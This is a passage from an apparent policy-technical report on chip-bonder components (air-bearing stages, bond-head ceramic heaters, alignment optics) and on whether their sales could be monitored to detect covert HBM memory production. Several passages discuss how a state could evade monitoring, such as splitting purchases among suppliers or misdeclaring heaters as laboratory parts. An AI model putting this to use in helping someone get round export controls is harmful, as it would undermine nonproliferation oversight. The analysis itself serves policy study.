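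Air bearings only push the carriage upwards, so something else has to hold it down. Newport uses a vacuum. Slocum, Basaran and Cortesi, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the motor, whose magnets attract the iron in its coils. They give this attraction as typically five times the driving force, so a motor that pushes with 200 newtons holds the carriage down with about 1,000. Compressors, filters and granite are ordinary industrial goods, so a state that wanted air bearings would mainly have to learn how to lap and assemble the bearings.

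### Air bearings and rails in bonders

An air film doesn't by itself make a bonder accurate. Stanford's *operating instructions finetech bonder* describes a laboratory machine whose operator floats the table with a foot pedal. Northern Arizona University has a manual bonder with an air-cushioned stage that is accurate only to ±10 micrometres, according to NAU's *Packaging Die Attach*. On a manual bonder, the air mainly lets a person slide the table easily.

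In its brochure, PI recommends ball-bearing stages for high-speed chip bonding in production and gantries with mechanical bearings for alignment and packaging. It reserves air bearings mostly for tasks such as inspecting and cutting wafers, and MKS lists wafer and bump inspection among the uses of its HybrYX air-bearing stage. Mechanical guides can repeat a position very well, and PI quotes ±0.05 micrometres for one crossed-roller stage, compared with ±0.08 for its largest air-bearing platform. Mechanical guides also withstand bonding forces better. If an air film had a stiffness of 100 newtons per micrometre, the 250-newton maximum force of Besi's thermocompression machine would compress it by about 2.5 micrometres, and an off-centre force would tilt the stage.

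Air bearings make more sense in a hybrid bonder than in a thermocompression bonder, because hybrid bonding needs less force and much cleaner surroundings. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* describes a hybrid bonder with 100-nanometre alignment and specifies ISO class 3 air in the working area. Class 3 allows a hundredth as many particles as class 5, which is an option on the thermocompression machine. Newport says its air-bearing carriage drops less contamination on the work below than a mechanical one. A patent, *Decoupled Floating Bonding Stage*, describes a bonding stage on air pads, with a magnetic drive and a gap between the stage and the carriage that moves it. Aerotech's *Multi-Head Air Bearing Gantry System* advertises a gantry for accurate pick-and-place work. Engineers have clearly considered air-bearing stages for bonding, but neither a patent nor a catalogue entry is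 good evidence that factories use them. A state building thermocompression bonders could most likely do without air bearings.

### One move and one cycle

Moving a bond head 300 millimetres takes least time if it accelerates for the first half of the distance and brakes for the second. With distance d and acceleration a, the time from rest to rest is

t = 2√(d/a)

At 20 metres per second squared, a 0.3-metre move takes 2√(0.3/20), or about 0.25 seconds. The head would reach 2.4 metres a second halfway, slightly above the top speed of 2 metres a second that DirectIndustry's *Multi-axis positioning system TELICA* lists for an ETEL gantry. Capping the speed at 2 metres a second adds only about 0.005 seconds.

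The machine also has to stop shaking before it can place a die. Suppose the head still shakes by 10 micrometres when the motor stops it, and the shaking halves every 0.05 seconds. The shaking then takes about 0.2 seconds to fall to 0.5 micrometres and about 0.4 seconds to fall to 0.05 micrometres, so a hybrid bonder could easily spend longer settling than moving. Good controllers shorten the settling time by calculating in advance the force each move will need. According to EPFL, when that prediction is more than 99 percent accurate, less than 1 percent of the energy from a stage's movement stays in the granite base.

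The two heads on Besi's thermocompression machine together place up to 1,000 dies an hour, so each head takes about 7.2 seconds per die. A Besi flyer lists 4,000 an hour for the same machine on work that doesn't require dipping the dies in flux, which cleans the metal so that solder will stick. Dipping alone can't explain the difference, because another machine in the flyer slows only from about 7,000 an hour to 6,000 when it dips. Heating and cooling probably account for most of the difference.

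The table shows what slower acceleration would cost if each die needed two 300-millimetre moves and nothing else changed.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | One move (s) | Full cycle (s) | Dies per head per hour | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 500 | none |
| 5 | 0.49 | 7.7 | 468 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 8.3 | 436 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 8.9 | 404 | 19% |

A stage with a twentieth of the acceleration would reduce output by less than a fifth. A poor stage would probably also settle more slowly. If each move at 5 metres per second squared needed an extra half second to settle, a head would place about 414 dies an hour, 17 percent fewer than the original, and the builder would need about a fifth more heads. Slower stages have the advantage of running cooler. At a quarter of the acceleration, the motor needs a quarter of the current and gives off a sixteenth of the heat per second. Each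 move takes twice as long, so it produces an eighth of the heat.

A slower stage reduces output more when the process is faster. Besi's hybrid bonder makes up to 2,000 cycles an hour in a dry run, without actual bonding. If a single head made all of them, each cycle would last 1.8 seconds, and the same slower stage at 5 metres per second squared would cut output by 21 percent even without extra settling. Asia Electronics Industry's *Fasford to Unveil New Die Bonder at SEMICON China* describes a Japanese machine that attaches 5,500 chips an hour, or one every 0.65 seconds. An extra half second per chip would cut that by more than 40 percent. Commercial buyers of such machines therefore have good reason to pay for the best motors, but the operators of a secret line stacking memory by thermocompression could accept slower ones and build a few more bonders.

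### Makers of motors, stages and controllers

Some bonder makers get their motors from within their own corporate group, which leaves no outside sale for a government to monitor. Fasford, for example, belongs to Fuji Corporation, and its new die bonder, the XERDIA, uses linear motors from Fuji Linear. The group showed the machine in Shanghai in March 2026 and planned to start selling it in June. Its accuracy of 3 micrometres is slightly worse than that of Besi's thermocompression machine.

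Other bonder makers can buy from independent suppliers such as ETEL. ETEL's *CHARON2 stacked platforms* explains that the company makes its own motors, electronics and controls and uses position sensors from its parent, HEIDENHAIN. ETEL's *TELICA* describes a double gantry with eight controlled axes that places parts to within ±1 micrometre on a blind move, meaning one without a final camera check. ETEL (2020) quotes its accuracy at 7,000 units an hour, which is far faster than thermocompression needs, and gives the smaller version's horizontal travels as 410 by 445 millimetres. Manufacturing Technology Insights' *ETEL* describes a later version, the TELICA HP, which has a special measuring frame for hybrid bonding. The same article gives the positioning accuracy needed for contacts 1 micrometre apart as about 50 nanometres.

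PI, based in Karlsruhe, Germany, makes its own linear motors and air bearings and bought a majority stake in the controller firm ACS. It has a service centre in China. Aerotech, in the United States, offers to design and produce a machine builder's whole motion system, according to its *Integrated Circuit & Wafer Packaging*. Akribis, in Singapore, also makes linear motors and stages. PBA Systems' exhibition entry, *PFG6000 Thermo Compression Bonding Gantry*, describes a ready-made gantry that combines motion, force control and heat management. A buyer could use it to skip much of the design work, but the entry doesn't name any bonder that uses it or give an accuracy figure.

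Complete gantries are easier to monitor than motors. A thermocompression gantry has one obvious purpose, and a new customer would need the supplier's help to fit a bond head and tune the controller. Motors, rails and general-purpose controllers also go into laser drills, circuit-board machines and wafer inspection tools. Fifty bonders with ten motorised axes each would need 500 motors, half a percent of the up to 100,000 custom units PI says it can deliver each year. A state that wanted to avoid attention could buy the parts from several suppliers and assemble the gantry itself.

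### Chinese stages

In *Advanced Packaging Hybrid Bonding Equipment Motion System*, Shanghai's Yinguan Semiconductor offers most of the motion parts of a hybrid bonder. An air-bearing platform makes the long, fast move, and a piezoelectric platform, driven by crystals that expand slightly under a voltage, makes the final correction with nanometre accuracy. For the vertical axis, Yinguan will customise magnetically levitated or water-cooled voice-coil motors, with options including a magnetic spring, which can carry the weight of the head so that the motor doesn't heat up just holding it.

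These claims come from Yinguan's own catalogue. Yinguan describes the hybrid-bonding plans of TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix at length but names none of its own customers and gives no test results. It lists Huazhuo Precision among the Chinese firms that have entered the hybrid-bonding equipment market. Huazhuo is the Chinese name of U-Precision, the stage maker that bought British encoders in 2020. Renishaw's account of U-Precision is promotional, but it is better evidence of Chinese ability than Yinguan's catalogue because it comes from a supplier rather than the stage maker.

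*Design of Control System for Multi-chip High-precision Die-bonding Equipment* describes a die bonder that a state laboratory, the Second Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, developed in-house. The institute says it did so because most high-precision die bonders in China came from abroad, took a long time to arrive, had poor after-sales service and might fall under an embargo at any time. It presents its machine as independent of foreign control. Like U-Precision's stages, the machine may still contain foreign parts, so it is better evidence of Chinese skill in building machines than in making motors.

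Stages used in production also have to last, and catalogue figures don't show whether they will. Besi specifies more than 95 percent uptime for its thermocompression machine. At 500 dies an hour and two long moves per die, a head running 95 percent of the time makes about 8 million moves a year. If each move is 300 millimetres, the head travels about 2,500 kilometres a year. The rails wear, and the cables to the head bend with every move. A commercial customer would want records from machines that had run for years. A government could keep spare stages and replace them when they failed, which would probably be enough for thermocompression.

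### Magnets from China

Foreign motor makers, in turn, depend on China for magnets. Strong, compact linear motors use rare-earth magnets, usually an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. China makes more than 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025). A Swiss or American motor in a bonder may well contain magnets from China, and magnet supply would not hold back a Chinese bonder programme.

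China introduced two sets of export controls in 2025. The rules of 4 April require exporters to get case-by-case permission to ship seven rare earths and permanent-magnet materials, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which magnet makers add to keep magnets strong when hot. Neodymium was never on that list, as a specialist at the Royal United Services Institute pointed out to S&P Global (2026). A motor that stays cool may be able to use magnets without the controlled elements, with some loss of performance.

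The October rules were much broader. They would have covered foreign products with components containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths, according to FDD. Neodymium magnets are about 30 percent rare earth by weight, so a linear motor with Chinese magnets would easily exceed that threshold. A German firm selling such motors to a Korean bonder maker could have needed a Chinese licence. Licence applications normally name the buyer and the use, so China would have gained a partial record of who buys precision motors, which is much the same information a verification system would need.

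China suspended the October rules for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) notes that the extension covers six notices but not the April controls. The licences for dysprosium and terbium were still in force in December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

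China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, while it held back shipments to the United States and, from January, restricted those to Japan (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*). Shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 13 percent lower than a year earlier and 20 percent lower than in July (MiningMX, 2026, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*).

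Bonders need so few magnets that a general shortage would hardly matter to their makers. HBM bonder sales of $350 million in nine months, at $1.25 million a machine, come to about 280 machines. If each contained 10 kilograms of magnets, together they would need less than 3 tonnes. A motor maker could keep several years' supply in a small storeroom. China could still do serious damage by refusing or delaying licences for particular firms, especially if they had no stock.

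China could use its power over rare-earth exports in a dispute over bonder parts. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it would keep helping European firms with rare-earth licences and hoped Europe would reciprocate on licences for Chinese buyers of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). If European governments began refusing motors or stages to Chinese bonder makers, the ministry could link rare-earth licences to those parts in the same way. It would have less reason to do so if monitoring only recorded the sales.

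## Bond heads and temperature control

A thermocompression bond head melts solder and lets it set again every few seconds while holding a thin chip still. Its heater is a small ceramic plate with an electric heating element inside. Toolmakers seem to design the rest of the head themselves, but at least some buy the heater from specialist ceramics firms. That makes the heater a better candidate for monitoring than most encoders and motors.

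### The parts of a bond head

*Contact heating device* (Yokoyama, Turumaru and colleagues), an expired patent from the Japanese ceramics firm Kyocera, describes the heated end of a bond head as a stack of four parts. The tool, a thin ceramic plate, touches the chip. The heater sits behind it, followed by an insulator that keeps heat from escaping upwards and a holder that attaches the stack to the machine.

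Vacuum holds the tool against the heater through a ring-shaped groove, so a technician can fit a different tool for each size of chip. A separate vacuum channel runs through all four parts and holds the chip against the tool. In older designs, a layer of glass joined the tool to the heater permanently, so damage to either meant replacing both.

To cool the heater, the machine blows gas through gaps 0.5 to 2 millimetres high between the heater and the insulator. More gas flows through grooves in the holder and keeps the holder and insulator at about 50 °C. If they got much hotter, they would expand and push the chip out of place.

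The holder hangs from the motors that press and tilt the head. The head on ASMPT's Firebird bonder has one force range from 0.1 to 30 newtons and another from 30 to 300, and it keeps the chip parallel to its target to within 3 micrometres over 33 millimetres (Eitan, 2026, *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*). *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding* (Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the American bonder maker Kulicke & Soffa, explains that a strong force can make the chip skid if it doesn't pass through the chip's centre.

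The controller relies on a sensor inside the heater, and the chip's temperature lags behind the reading. In Kulicke & Soffa's tests, the far side of a chip 125 micrometres thick reached each temperature about 0.165 seconds after the sensor did. At a heating rate of 200 °C a second, the far side was about 33 °C cooler than the sensor. The controller therefore held the heater at its peak of 280 °C for half a second, which brought the far side to within about 5 °C of that temperature.

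Builders also need to check the temperature at the chip itself. Besi offers a sensor, accurate to ±1 °C between 20 and 240 °C, that technicians can move from machine to machine. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Experimental and Numerical Thermal Analysis for Advanced Flip Chip Thermo-Compression Bonding*, used arrays of tiny sensors on a chip because temperatures inside a bond are hard to measure.

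### Fast, even heating without movement

Fast heating improves the joints as well as the output. When the head adds a chip to a stack, the solder under the new chip should melt while the joints further down stay solid. If the heat arrives slowly, it spreads down the stack, softening the lower joints and changing the gaps between the chips. Colosimo and colleagues successfully stacked four thin chips with no filler between them by heating at nearly 200 °C a second. At about 100 °C a second, some lower joints melted again whenever the top ones bonded well.

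Solder also moves out of place if it stays liquid for too long. Colosimo and colleagues modelled two neighbouring joints, one on a short copper track and one on a long track that drew away more heat. With heating at 100 °C a second, the solder on the short track stayed molten 0.42 seconds longer than the solder on the long track. At 200 °C a second, the difference fell to 0.3 seconds.

Uneven heating causes a similar problem across the whole chip, since the solder in a hot corner may flow out of its joint before the solder in a cold corner has melted. On a chip of about 9 by 10 millimetres, Kulicke & Soffa's heater kept the temperature uniform to within ±5 °C during heating and ±2 °C at the peak. A less even heater can still melt every joint if the controller holds the peak temperature longer, but this reduces output and gives the hottest solder more time to flow.

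The heater also expands as it warms. An aluminium nitride plate 2 millimetres thick gets 1.8 micrometres thicker when it is heated by 200 °C. Even that small expansion would squeeze the molten joints, so the head has to rise by the same amount.

A state with a slow heater would have some ways around these problems. In the film process that Samsung and Micron have used, the film between the chips largely hardens during each bond, so it would probably hold the lower chips in place if their solder melted again. SK hynix's mass reflow needs no fast heater, but Eitan notes that it makes warping and the gaps between chips hard to control.

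### Why toolmakers use nitride ceramics

The heater has to withstand a large temperature change every few seconds. Lin, in *Advanced Ceramic Heaters*, compared possible materials for the American heater maker Watlow. Alumina, a cheaper ceramic, would develop about three times as much internal stress as aluminium nitride, because it expands more and conducts heat less well. In Lin's model, temperatures also varied by only 1.1 °C across the surface of aluminium nitride, compared with 7.4 °C for silicon nitride.

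Watlow had reason to favour aluminium nitride because it sells heaters made of it. Kyocera sells silicon nitride heaters for the same job. Its *Energy Conversion Devices* gives their thermal conductivity as 20 to 25 watts per metre per kelvin, while Lin gives more than 140 for aluminium nitride. But silicon nitride expands less, and Yokoyama and colleagues ask for a conductivity of only 10 in the heater, provided the tool in front of it has at least 100. A conductive tool can therefore even out the heat from a less conductive heater.

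Both ceramics are much better than the metal heaters they replaced. According to Yokoyama and colleagues, a head with a titanium or molybdenum heater took at least 20 seconds to cool from 400 to 100 °C, even with a water jacket.

Watlow makes its heaters by sealing the heating element inside unfired ceramic and firing the two together in a nitrogen furnace. Its engineers use computer models to vary the heating power across the plate so that the surface temperature stays even. A patent on Justia, *Thermocompression bonding apparatus and method*, describes a heater divided into separately controlled elements, with cooling channels between them.

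### The time for one bond

The length of a bonding cycle depends on how far the temperature has to rise and fall:

t = ΔT/h + ΔT/c + w

ΔT is the temperature change, h and c are the heating and cooling rates, and w is the time for everything else. In the film process, the head can't be hotter than about 80 °C when it picks up a chip, or the film may melt and stick to the pickup tool. Heating from 80 °C to 280 °C gives a ΔT of 200 °C.

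Heating at 150 °C a second takes 1.3 seconds, and cooling at 50 °C a second takes 4 seconds. If the head presses at peak temperature for 1 second and spends 1.5 seconds picking up, moving, aligning and placing the chip, the cycle lasts 7.8 seconds and the head makes about 460 bonds an hour. The table covers other rates.

| Heating (°C/s) | Cooling (°C/s) | Full cycle (s) | Bonds per head per hour |
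|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 7.8 | 460 |
| 300 | 50 | 7.2 | 502 |
| 150 | 100 | 5.8 | 617 |
| 75 | 50 | 9.2 | 393 |
| 150 | 25 | 11.8 | 304 |

Doubling the cooling rate raises output by 34 percent, compared with 9 percent for doubling the heating rate. Colosimo and colleagues suggest that, in a process without film, the head can save some cooling time by releasing the chip at around 200 °C, once the solder has set, and cooling on its way back to pick up the next one.

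Cooling is slower than heating because more current speeds up heating, but heat leaves only as fast as air or water can carry it off. Lin calculated that an aluminium nitride heater would take more than 250 seconds to cool from 400 to 50 °C in still air, about 55 seconds in a strong air stream, and 8.7 seconds (an average of 40 °C a second) with water running through a steel block behind it. Kulicke & Soffa averaged about 135 °C a second from 280 to 160 °C using room-temperature air. Colosimo and colleagues point out that a cooling rate means little without its temperature range, because cooling slows as the heater nears air temperature.

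The estimate of 460 bonds an hour is close to the 500 per head that Besi specifies, but Besi's head heats and cools faster. It would take 3 seconds in total to heat by 200 °C and cool back down, leaving 4.2 seconds of its 7.2-second cycle for other work. If the slower head also needed 4.2 seconds for other work, it would make about 380 bonds an hour, 24 percent fewer than Besi's. A secret programme could make up that loss with about a third more heads.

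Other published figures vary widely. In 2014, Colosimo and colleagues put typical output at 300 to 400 bonds an hour for a machine with two heads. They aimed for 1,000 to 2,000 and calculated a ceiling of just above 3,000 for a process with a temperature swing of only 80 °C. SEMES now advertises up to 6,000 an hour and an accuracy of ±1 micrometre for its HBM bonder, according to *HBM 쌓고 보이지 않는 먼지까지 잡는다…K반도체 장비 총출동* (권, 2026), a report from a Seoul trade fair. If the machine had two heads, each would have only 1.2 seconds per chip, so it probably has more heads or presses several chips at once.

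### Making the head and buying the heater

The large bonder makers appear to design their own heads, so governments probably could not rely on watching firms that sell complete ones. Kulicke & Soffa developed both its head and its heater. Besi advertises its own seven-axis head, tool holder and heated tool, though it may still buy the ceramic inside. Chipmakers also help develop the machines. Intel spent more than a decade working on thermocompression bonders with their makers and owned nearly 300 of them, according to SemiAnalysis. A new bonder maker would have to learn much of this without a customer like Intel.

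The evidence that firms buy heaters is better. The Asia Business Daily's *Mico Expected to Grow Through Localization of Key TC Bonding Components* reports an analysis by GL Research, which calls the pulse heater a core part of the bonder and says the industry has traditionally depended on Japanese suppliers. A pulse heater warms up quickly when a burst of current passes through it. The Korean firm Mico now makes ceramic ones for both the upper and lower sides of the bond. The analysis is a stockbroker-style note that favours Mico, but it is consistent with Kyocera's long record in heaters for bonding.

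Some heater makers publish heating rates, and others publish power density. Watlow's aluminium nitride heater reached nearly 150 °C a second in Lin's tests at 1,000 watts per square inch (155 watts per square centimetre). Eurotherm's *ULTRAMIC® Advanced Ceramic Heaters* still lists 150 °C a second as the top rate. Bach Resistor Ceramics, a German firm, makes silicon nitride heaters with up to 150 watts per square centimetre, according to DirectIndustry's *Ceramic Heating Elements*, so they may heat about as fast. Durex's *Ceramic Heater* advertises twice that power density for aluminium nitride. A higher power density doesn't guarantee faster heating, because a thick heater takes more energy to warm than a thin one.

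*Advanced Ceramic Heaters Improve IC Packaging and System Performance* (2007) gave 100 °C a second as a typical requirement for chip packaging, with a cycle of 7 to 15 seconds. A state trying to copy a basic thermocompression heater would be aiming for performance that Watlow reached almost twenty years ago. The requirements for commercial HBM are still changing, and Eitan says that ASMPT's next heaters will heat and cool faster.

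### Chinese heaters

Chinese firms already make nitride ceramics, and some make heaters from them. In DirectIndustry's *Hot-pressed Aluminum Nitride Cover Plate Heater*, Innovacera announced an aluminium nitride heater plate only 0.75 millimetres thick, which it described as a first for China. It admitted that many pieces chipped or scratched during machining. A high rejection rate would matter much less to a government that needed a few hundred heaters than to a company selling thousands of cheap ones.

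Most of the Chinese effort seems to go into other machines. DirectIndustry's *China Advances in Domestic Production of Ceramic Heaters for Semiconductor Industry*, also from Innovacera, discusses heaters for depositing and etching thin films on wafers. Those heaters have to be large and heat evenly, but they don't need to warm up by 200 °C in about a second. Innovacera's *Introduction for Our New Developed AIN Heaters* claims outstanding temperature consistency, which is too vague to compare with Kulicke & Soffa's ±2 °C.

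Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *晶圆键合台温度均匀性提升研究*, reported measurements from a different type of bonder, one that joins whole 200-millimetre wafers. The team came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, Southeast University and the Second Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, which also built the die bonder described earlier. They traced the uneven temperature to the way the heating wires were wound. Turning the upper heater by 50 degrees, so that its hot areas lay over the lower heater's cold ones, cut the overall variation from 3.2 to 1.3 percent. The researchers clearly know how to measure and correct uneven heating, but unlike a die bonder, a wafer bonder heats slowly and has no thin chip hanging from its head.

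Evidence on how long Chinese heaters last is hard to find. Chinese firms can probably make a heater that warms quickly and evenly within a few years, if they don't already, since they have the materials and Mico has shown that a newcomer can enter the business. That is a guess based on related products. A test that ran a Chinese heater at 150 °C a second, mapped its temperature and counted the cycles to failure would be much better evidence.

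### How often heaters wear out

Each bond stretches and shrinks the heater slightly, and eventually the ceramic or its heating element fails. Watlow cycled a batch of heaters between 100 and 700 °C and estimated an average life of about 460,000 cycles. At 500 bonds an hour, a bond head would reach that number in 920 hours, or 38 days. If it ran 95 percent of the time, it would need about nine heaters a year.

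Bonding should be gentler on the heater, because the temperature changes by about 200 °C instead of 600 °C. If that made heaters last ten times as long, each head would need about one a year. The tool in front of the heater can also fail early. Colosimo and colleagues warn that paste or film can creep over the edge of a chip thinner than about 100 micrometres and foul the tool, and HBM chips are much thinner. But the tool is a simple plate held on by vacuum, so it's easier to copy and replace than a heater.

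A short life would be one of the easier faults to tolerate in a Chinese heater. If a heater lasted only 46,000 cycles, a technician would have to replace it about every four days. If each change and recalibration took an hour, the head would lose about 1 percent of its output. Uneven heating would be much worse because it could ruin whole stacks. Frequent replacements would matter more if the heaters were foreign, since the builder would have to keep ordering them or build up a large stock.

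### Recognising a heater when it is sold

A bonding heater has some unusual features. Watlow's *ULTRAMIC™ 600 Temperature Ramping Capabilities* describes one with vacuum holes and grooves and a surface flat to 0.05 millimetres. Bach Resistor Ceramics' *Heating strip* lists laser-cut vacuum grooves, holes for temperature sensors and a surface ground flat to within 10 micrometres. An engineer who saw all of these on a small plate that could heat by 150 °C a second would probably suspect it came from a bonder.

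A customs officer probably wouldn't recognize a ceramic heater as a part for a chip-packaging machine, because similar heaters have many other uses. Kyocera developed its silicon nitride heaters as glow plugs for diesel engines and also sells them as gas igniters. Pharmaceutical Networking reports that Watlow markets the same family of heaters to makers of chemical analysis instruments such as mass spectrometers and gas chromatographs. A careful buyer could order plain plates, claim they were for laboratory instruments and cut the grooves itself. Even an honestly described heater might be meant for ordinary chip packaging or for attaching the connectors of a display screen. INGS's *Display-related equipment* describes a pulse-heated head for displays that reaches 450 °C in two seconds.

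The heater's supplier has a better chance of noticing, because heaters are often custom-made. Kyocera asks customers for the voltage, heating performance, size, shape and application. Bach also works to order and makes all its products in one German factory, where an inspector could compare the drawings with the customer list. But Cerameric openly advertises its *SEMIXICON Aluminum Nitride (AlN) Pulse Heater* for chip assembly, so some buyers may be able to get a suitable design without explaining much.

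Orders for HBM heaters are also less likely than encoder orders to go unnoticed among ordinary sales. New HBM bonders, at the 2025 rate of about 370 a year and with two heads each, would need about 750 heaters a year. A secret programme that built 50 such bonders would need 100 heaters, or 13 percent of that number, whereas its encoders would be well under 1 percent of one firm's output. The heater share would be smaller in practice because ordinary sales also include spares and heaters for other packaging firms.

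The temperature controller is a poor candidate for monitoring. Watlow ran its own heating test with a standard catalogue controller. In Lin's tests, a self-tuning controller limited the heater's overshoot above 400 °C to no more than 5 °C, even when heating at 150 °C a second. Ordinary factories use controllers of this kind for ovens and moulds.

Monitoring the heaters would require help from at least Japan, the United States, Germany and South Korea. Mico already supplies packaging firms in Greater China, according to the GL Research analysis.

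## Alignment cameras

Besides good motors and heaters, a bonder needs cameras, calibration and software to place the chip on the right contacts. China makes so many industrial cameras and image sensors that ordinary visible-light cameras are hardly worth monitoring. Short-wave infrared cameras, which can image through silicon, are rarer and often need export licences, but a thermocompression bonder can work without them.

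### From photographs to a correction

Chipmakers print small alignment marks, such as crosses or circles, on the die and on the place where it should go. Software finds these marks in images from the upward- and downward-looking cameras. One mark on each part gives the sideways and forward errors, and a second mark near the opposite edge gives the rotation. If one mark lines up and another 10 millimetres away is off by 1 micrometre, the die is rotated by 0.1 milliradians (1 micrometre divided by 10 millimetres).

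On Besi's thermocompression machine, each picture covers only about 2 millimetres, far less than the width of an HBM stack, so a single picture can't include marks at opposite edges of the stack. If the head or camera moves between pictures, any error in that movement becomes an error in the measured angle.

Many bonders also can't image the chips during the final press. *Superconducting flip-chip devices using indium microspheres on Au-passivated Nb or NbN* (2024) describes a laboratory bonder from the German firm Finetech whose microscope moves out of the way before a lever presses the chips together. If the upper chip slips, the operator can't see or correct it. VTT, a Finnish research centre, has a Finetech machine rated at ±0.3 micrometres, but according to *Photonic Integrated Circuit Platform on 3 μm Thick Silicon‐on‐Insulator*, this rating doesn't guarantee the position after bonding.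 VTT had to adjust its bonding conditions to achieve about 0.5 micrometres, and a sharper camera would not have helped.

### Finding a centre more finely than the blur

A lens spreads each point of light into a small blur, and two points that are too close together merge into one. The smallest separation a lens can resolve is

d = 0.61λ/NA

λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres and a lens with an NA of 0.28, d is 0.61 × 0.55/0.28, or 1.2 micrometres. Doubling the NA would halve the blur, but it would also cut the depth that stays in focus to a quarter, and such lenses usually have to sit closer to the chip.

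This limit applies to telling two points apart. Locating one mark of known shape is easier, because a blurred circle is still symmetrical and its centre stays in the same place. Software can find the centre by fitting a circle to hundreds of points along the blurred edge.

Suppose the mark is a circle 50 micrometres across, with an edge 157 micrometres long. Points closer together than the 1.2-micrometre blur mostly repeat the same information, so the edge provides about 130 independent measurements. If each has a random error of 0.1 micrometres, the error in the centre along each axis is

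0.1 × √(2/130) ≈ 0.012 micrometres

That is 12 nanometres, a hundredth of the resolution limit. The fit averages out only random errors. Uneven lighting or a chipped mark can shift many edge points in the same direction, which shifts the calculated centre too.

The shape of the mark also matters. Woychik and colleagues compared two alignment methods on their hybrid bonder. Both met the machine's specification, but the one that used circles performed better than the one that used crosses. A circle has edges facing every direction, which may explain some of the difference.

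Gratings can give even finer measurements. When one grating lies over another with slightly different spacing, broad light and dark bands called moiré fringes appear. With spacings of 6.0 and 6.2 micrometres, sliding the finer grating by 0.1 micrometres moves the bands by 3.1 micrometres, which a camera can easily measure. The pattern repeats, so the machine first has to get close by another method. *Moiré-Based Alignment Using Centrosymmetric Grating Marks for High-Precision Wafer Bonding* describes a wafer bonder that uses ordinary image processing to reduce the error to about 5 micrometres, then moiré fringes to reduce it to tens of nanometres.

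### Calibrating two cameras

Software needs the true scale of the picture to convert pixels to distances. *High-Precision Wafer Bonding Alignment Mark Using Moiré Fringes and Digital Grating* describes a working bonder whose camera has pixels 1.67 micrometres wide and a lens with a nominal magnification of five. Each pixel should therefore cover 0.334 micrometres of the wafer, but calibration gave 0.360 micrometres. Without that correction, the software would misplace a mark 100 micrometres from the centre of the picture by about 7 micrometres, far more than the blur.

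With one camera looking up and another looking down, the builder also has to know the distance between the two cameras' centres. The correction for each axis is

correction = target position − die position + c

Each camera measures a position from the centre of its own picture, and c accounts for the distance between those centres. Any error in c shifts every die by the same amount. An aluminium bracket that holds the cameras 100 millimetres apart lengthens by about 0.23 micrometres if it warms by 0.1 kelvin. Combined with an error of 12 nanometres from each camera, the total is still about 0.23 micrometres, and perfect cameras would reduce it by less than a nanometre. A thermocompression bonder with a tolerance of 2 micrometres can tolerate that error, but a hybrid bonder would miss its 0.2-micrometre specification.

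A builder can reduce the error by using a bracket that expands less or by regularly pointing both cameras at a shared reference mark. EV Group, an Austrian maker of wafer bonders, uses two microscopes that focus on a common plane, and recalibrates that plane for each alignment. *Novel Bonding technologies for wafer-level transparent packaging of MOEMS* (2008) reports that this method kept errors after bonding below 1 micrometre at three sigma. That is tighter than Besi's thermocompression specification, though joining whole wafers is a different job from placing thousands of dies.

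Some bonders avoid the problem by using one camera for both parts. *Development of Readout Interconnections for the Si-W Calorimeter of SiD* (2011) describes a Finetech machine whose single camera shows the die and the substrate overlaid in one image. Once they line up, an arm swings the die down onto the substrate. The arm has to follow the same path each time, so the machine relies on a good pivot rather than camera calibration. The machine is accurate to 5 micrometres, which would be too coarse for HBM.

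### Seeing through silicon

A machine can also align parts with one camera by using infrared light, which can show a mark underneath the die. In the patent *Bond Alignment Method for High Accuracy and High Throughput*, the machine centres the lower mark in the camera's view while the upper part is out of the way. It then brings in the upper part and lines up its mark with the lower one, which the camera sees through the silicon. Both marks stay in view, so the machine doesn't need to know the distance between two cameras. VTT also uses infrared microscopes to check the alignment after bonding.

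Silicon absorbs visible light but is nearly transparent at wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres. Ordinary image sensors are also made of silicon and detect light by absorbing it, so they cannot detect the wavelengths that pass most easily through a chip. Short-wave infrared cameras usually use sensors made of indium gallium arsenide, which absorbs this light.

HBM dies are so thin that an ordinary silicon camera might still be good enough. The table shows roughly how much light would remain after a round trip through a die 30 micrometres thick, ignoring reflections.

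| Wavelength (µm) | Light surviving | Resolution limit at NA 0.28 (µm) | Sensor material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (green) | almost none | 1.2 | Silicon |
| 0.94 | a third | 2.0 | Silicon |
| 1.00 | two thirds | 2.2 | Silicon, with weak response |
| 1.20 | nearly all | 2.6 | Indium gallium arsenide |

At 1.00 micrometre, a silicon camera would need a bright lamp or a long exposure, but the die would let most of the light through. The metal wiring on a chip blocks infrared light at all these wavelengths, so the designer has to leave a clear window around each mark. Infrared images are also blurrier than images taken in green light, although fitting the shape of the mark helps with this too.

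A small laboratory can build an infrared alignment system. *A 3D-Printed Millimeter-Wave Inline Waveguide-to-Coplanar-Waveguide Transition to Enable Dense Spectrometer Arrays* (2026) describes a research group that built its own chip bonder with three microscopes on a motorised stage. One gave a wide view, and a short-wave infrared microscope was used for fine alignment. The third had a depth of field of only ±1.6 micrometres, so the group could measure tilt by finding the height at which each part of a surface came into focus. The group moved the chips with hand-turned micrometers, which would be much too slow for making memory, but the project shows that a determined buyer could obtain the optics.

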